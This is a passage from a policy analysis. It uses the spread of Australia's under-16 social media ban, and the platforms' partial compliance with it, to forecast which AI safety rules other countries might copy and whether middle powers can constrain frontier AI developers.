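Smaller studies give similar results but are less reliable. A *British Medical Journal* study found that 85% of a group of Australians aged 12 to 17 still used restricted platforms, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). That age range includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who may legally have accounts. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had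 kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024, but the survey could have missed a modest change because it was small and the two groups consisted of different teenagers.

Britain therefore can't have acted because the Australian law had cut children's use of social media. When it announced its ban, the main official figures, eSafety's from March, showed that about seven in ten children with accounts on the largest platforms still had them. Ministers could have learned that such a law was popular, since Australia's parliament had passed it with overwhelming support, and that no large platform had left the country. This fits Gilardi's point that policymakers watch how a reform affects the politicians behind it. Britain may also have been emulating an ally, and the evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

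### How companies and the United States responded

The ten platforms stayed in Australia and complied in part. Meta said it had removed more than 1.5 million accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia's social media ban* (2026). In July 2026, testers who had helped design the country's age-check regime opened 50 accounts, giving their age as 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*). Sixteen-year-olds are allowed accounts, but a 14-year-old could have given the same age. Children had easier ways to get round the limit than a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and only 7% of Australian children said they had used one to do so.

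The list does not cover this kind of evasion. The companies did enough to claim compliance, without leaving the market or moving anything abroad. To win a penalty, eSafety, the regulator, must prove in court that this was not enough by showing which steps were open to each platform, what they would have cost and which ones the platform took.

The government tried to make that easier with a bill to strengthen enforcement powers, which the Senate sent to an eight-week inquiry in July. One senator asked why Parliament should double a fine that the regulator had never imposed (McGuirk, *Australian prime minister condemns delay of changes to child social media ban*, 2026). By October the maximum fine had doubled to A$109.2 million, and the regulator could demand documents and question current and former staff, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which cites Bloomberg. The communications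 minister, Anika Wells, then said she expected legal action over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, as The News International reported in *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). Reddit and an Australian rights group had challenges to the law before the High Court in November.

Companies resisted more openly in Malaysia, whose rule required platforms to check government identity documents. They declined to comply, citing data security, and the government postponed the ban from June 2026 to January 2027. Australia had let platforms choose their own method, which made its law easier to follow but also made it easier for them to do the checks poorly.

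The American government responded more mildly to Australia's age limit than to digital services taxes. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Australia's online safety commissioner to testify about what her work meant for free speech. No American tariff is known to have targeted the limit. This fits the trade cases, where rules that cost American companies money drew the most complaints. Several American states have also passed age limits, which makes it harder for Washington to call Australia's limit discriminatory.

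### Extending the rule to companion chatbots

Australia has regulated AI companion chatbots, which are programs designed to act as a friend or romantic partner, without applying the age limit to them. In 2026 the lower house amended a bill to require online services to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. The amendment does not bar children from using chatbots (Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*). Parliament passed the law in November. It covers AI chatbot providers and gives online services specific duties towards under-18s (Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*). Companies that fail to prevent foreseeable harm could face multibillion-dollar fines, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety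 law* (2026).

One argument for a chatbot age limit was that children shut out of social media would turn to AI instead. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that eSafety's study found no statistically significant change in children's use of chatbots. But most children kept their social media, so few had a reason to look for a substitute. It is also too early to look for other jurisdictions copying Australia's chatbot duties, and any that adopt similar rules could also have drawn on California's law on companion chatbots, passed in October 2025.

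### What the test changes

The list was right about ease of drafting, public concern and the small part that results play, but wrong about how rules spread. When a rule fits in one sentence and parents in dozens of countries already want something like it, news coverage seems to spread it as well as a treaty would. The list also needs a tenth condition, that someone outside the company can check compliance. This affects whether companies obey a rule rather than whether other countries copy it. Getty could not show where Stability AI had trained its model, and eSafety has spent a year gathering evidence about age checks, although teenagers could describe how those checks work.

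### Five possible safety rules

The table applies the revised list to five rules that a middle power might consider. The entries are judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Rule | Cost to developers | Drafting | Public concern | Carrier so far | Can an outsider check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Low | Easy | Moderate | EU and California laws | Rarely |
| Test models above a compute threshold | Moderate | Hard | Low | EU, Korean and California laws | Partly, if testers get access |
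| Label synthetic media | Low | Easy | High | EU law | Yes, for each image |
| License developers | High | Hard | Low | None | Yes |
| Ban a capability | Low or very high | Easy to state, hard to define | High for weapons | None | Only with expert tests |

Other countries will probably copy the duty to **report serious incidents** but define those incidents differently. Governments can adopt it quickly by adding it to channels they already run for data breaches or cyberattacks, as many in Schwab and colleagues' sample have done, though these channels miss some AI failures. Definitions already differ between California's law and the EU's, which sort harms into different categories, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that Schwab and colleagues cite. Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A developer would therefore file different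 reports in different places but would not have to change its model. The weakest part of this forecast is the assumption that the duty burdens companies little. A report takes little work to write but can start an investigation or a lawsuit, so companies may lobby harder against the duty than the paperwork alone would justify, or decide that few incidents are serious.

Most other legislatures will probably ignore **testing above a compute threshold**. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, only the EU and South Korea attach duties to a threshold, though California, which the sample leaves out, does so too. The public has little idea what a threshold is, and CCIA already calls Korea's discriminatory. The rule could still spread in practice, because a test that a developer runs for the EU covers the same model in Chile. Some developers may also avoid the rule by training models just under the threshold.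 This forecast rests mainly on how few governments have adopted a threshold, which is weak evidence because Korea's duties have been in force for less than a year. A serious accident with a large model could make the public care, and governments would then have existing thresholds to copy.

**Labelling synthetic media** is the rule most likely to be copied. Like the social media age limit, it is simple to state, popular and aimed at products people see every day. Korea and the EU already require labels, and large companies can add them at little cost. Governments will probably copy the rule and large companies mostly comply with it, but people who want to deceive will crop the label out or use a model that never adds one. The weakest part of this forecast is the assumption that companies comply with rules that cost them little. Asking for proof of age doesn't cost much either, and nine platforms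 out of ten didn't do it.

**Licensing developers** would require them to get a government's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. A middle power has no frontier developer to license, so it would have to require a licence to sell models there, and a developer might then withhold its model until a larger market had approved it. Other governments would probably ignore such a rule, much as most of them ignored Sweden's licence for computer files. The comparison with Sweden is the weakest part of this argument, because Sweden had to license thousands of organisations, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Countries already license medicines and aircraft, and smaller regulators often rely on approvals from larger ones. If the United States began to license models, a small country could easily recognise those licences.

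**Banning a capability** means forbidding any model that can do a certain thing, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, even if nobody has used it that way. Governments find it much easier to ban conduct. In Schwab and colleagues' data, prohibitions concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so a regulator usually has to wait for the harm. A capability ban needs a test with an agreed pass mark, and governments rarely set one. A developer whose safeguards already block the capability can endorse the ban without changing anything. For other developers, compliance could mean retraining the model, and they would probably withhold it from a small market instead. Most governments are therefore likely to copy bans on uses and ignore bans on capabilities. The line between the two is not always clear, though, which weakens this forecast.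 The EU's nudify ban covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures, which comes close to banning a capability. The EU adopted it within a year of Australia's first formal warning.

### Whether middle powers should try to constrain developers

These forecasts bear on a dispute about whether middle powers should try to constrain frontier AI developers. Leicht thinks they should stop trying and govern deployment instead. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, Leicht argues that European technology rules used to have effects abroad while few politicians elsewhere paid attention to them, but that AI has ended this because the US government now treats control of AI development as a strategic interest. Leicht cites the repeated delays to the AI Act as a sign that even the EU can't confidently enforce rules on frontier developers.

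A country that fears losing access to an AI model is badly placed to threaten to exclude it. Events in June 2026 support this argument. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access, though it afterwards lifted the order.

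Two facts count against Leicht's argument. First, governing deployment doesn't avoid confrontation. Malaysia's and Australia's age limits are both deployment rules, and large companies refused to follow one and only partly followed the other. Second, Leicht concedes in an earlier essay, *The Awareness Gap*, that there would be some leverage if large parts of the world adopted rules that slowed the spread of AI. The great powers would still have their home markets, but developers would attract "less ambitious investment". Leicht presents this as a desperate move rather than a good one. It would seriously weaken the argument if a developer changed a frontier model worldwide to satisfy a government outside the United States and China. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 could produce such a case.

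Schwab and colleagues hold that a government can close the gaps in its own rules before countries agree on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Their best argument is that much of what this requires already exists. Four in five of the public bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision in every area the study covers, from assessing risk to reporting incidents, although only five have more than one in each. But three quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. A legislature could add a definition, widen a reporting duty or let its testing institute demand information, all without other countries' agreement. Countries could also build on these changes in a later treaty.

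The Australian age limit is a reason for caution about this view. Australia had a binding law, an experienced regulator and large fines, yet the share of children using social media changed by only about four percentage points in three months. Closing a legal gap can leave conduct almost unchanged. Schwab and colleagues' position would look weak if several countries gave their institutes legal powers and developers responded by ending voluntary testing there. Even one case of a developer fixing a model because of a country's incident reports would make the position look strong.

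Schwab and colleagues disagree with Leicht less than it seems. Both expect deployment rules to matter most for now, and Schwab and colleagues do not claim that one middle power can bind a frontier laboratory by treaty. They disagree about whether to impose duties on developers. Leicht considers such duties counterproductive, while Schwab and colleagues point out that a model's dangerous abilities are determined during training, so a rule on its use comes too late to prevent them.

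Supporters of a bloc think each country is too small to matter alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China, but that together they can keep some control over their technology. Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* takes Australia's social media age limit as its model. Countries can set conditions on access to their markets, and an AI company might ignore one government but would struggle to ignore many. This is the strongest of the three positions in theory, because a developer pays for a change to its model only once, however many countries require it.

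The age limits also show the weakness of copying. They spread quickly but produced no common rule, so a platform faces a different age, list of services and kind of check in almost every country that acted. Each government got its own law without the bargaining power of a single market. The EU's proposal could create one rule for 27 countries, but only because the EU can override its members. The Lowy Institute also mentions a joint statement by ASEAN leaders and Japan on keeping a choice of technology providers, but that statement sets no condition on anyone.

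Blocs are also vulnerable to separate deals, like those that Malaysia and South Korea each made with Washington in 2025. According to a Chatham House study cited by Schwab and colleagues, global coordination is blocked while companies hold the data on what models can do, and will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The case for a bloc would be much weaker if members dropped a joint condition once the United States offered them individual terms, or if developers withheld a model from the whole group and did not return.

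Winter-Levy argues that middle powers should also seek bargaining power by supplying something the US AI industry needs, because the United States would then hesitate to cut them off. How much they need this leverage depends on what Winter-Levy calls the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a country loses little when a developer withholds its best model, so its rules become more credible. But cheaper models can then do much of what the frontier models do, including the harmful things, so a rule that binds only the leading developers would control less of the risk.
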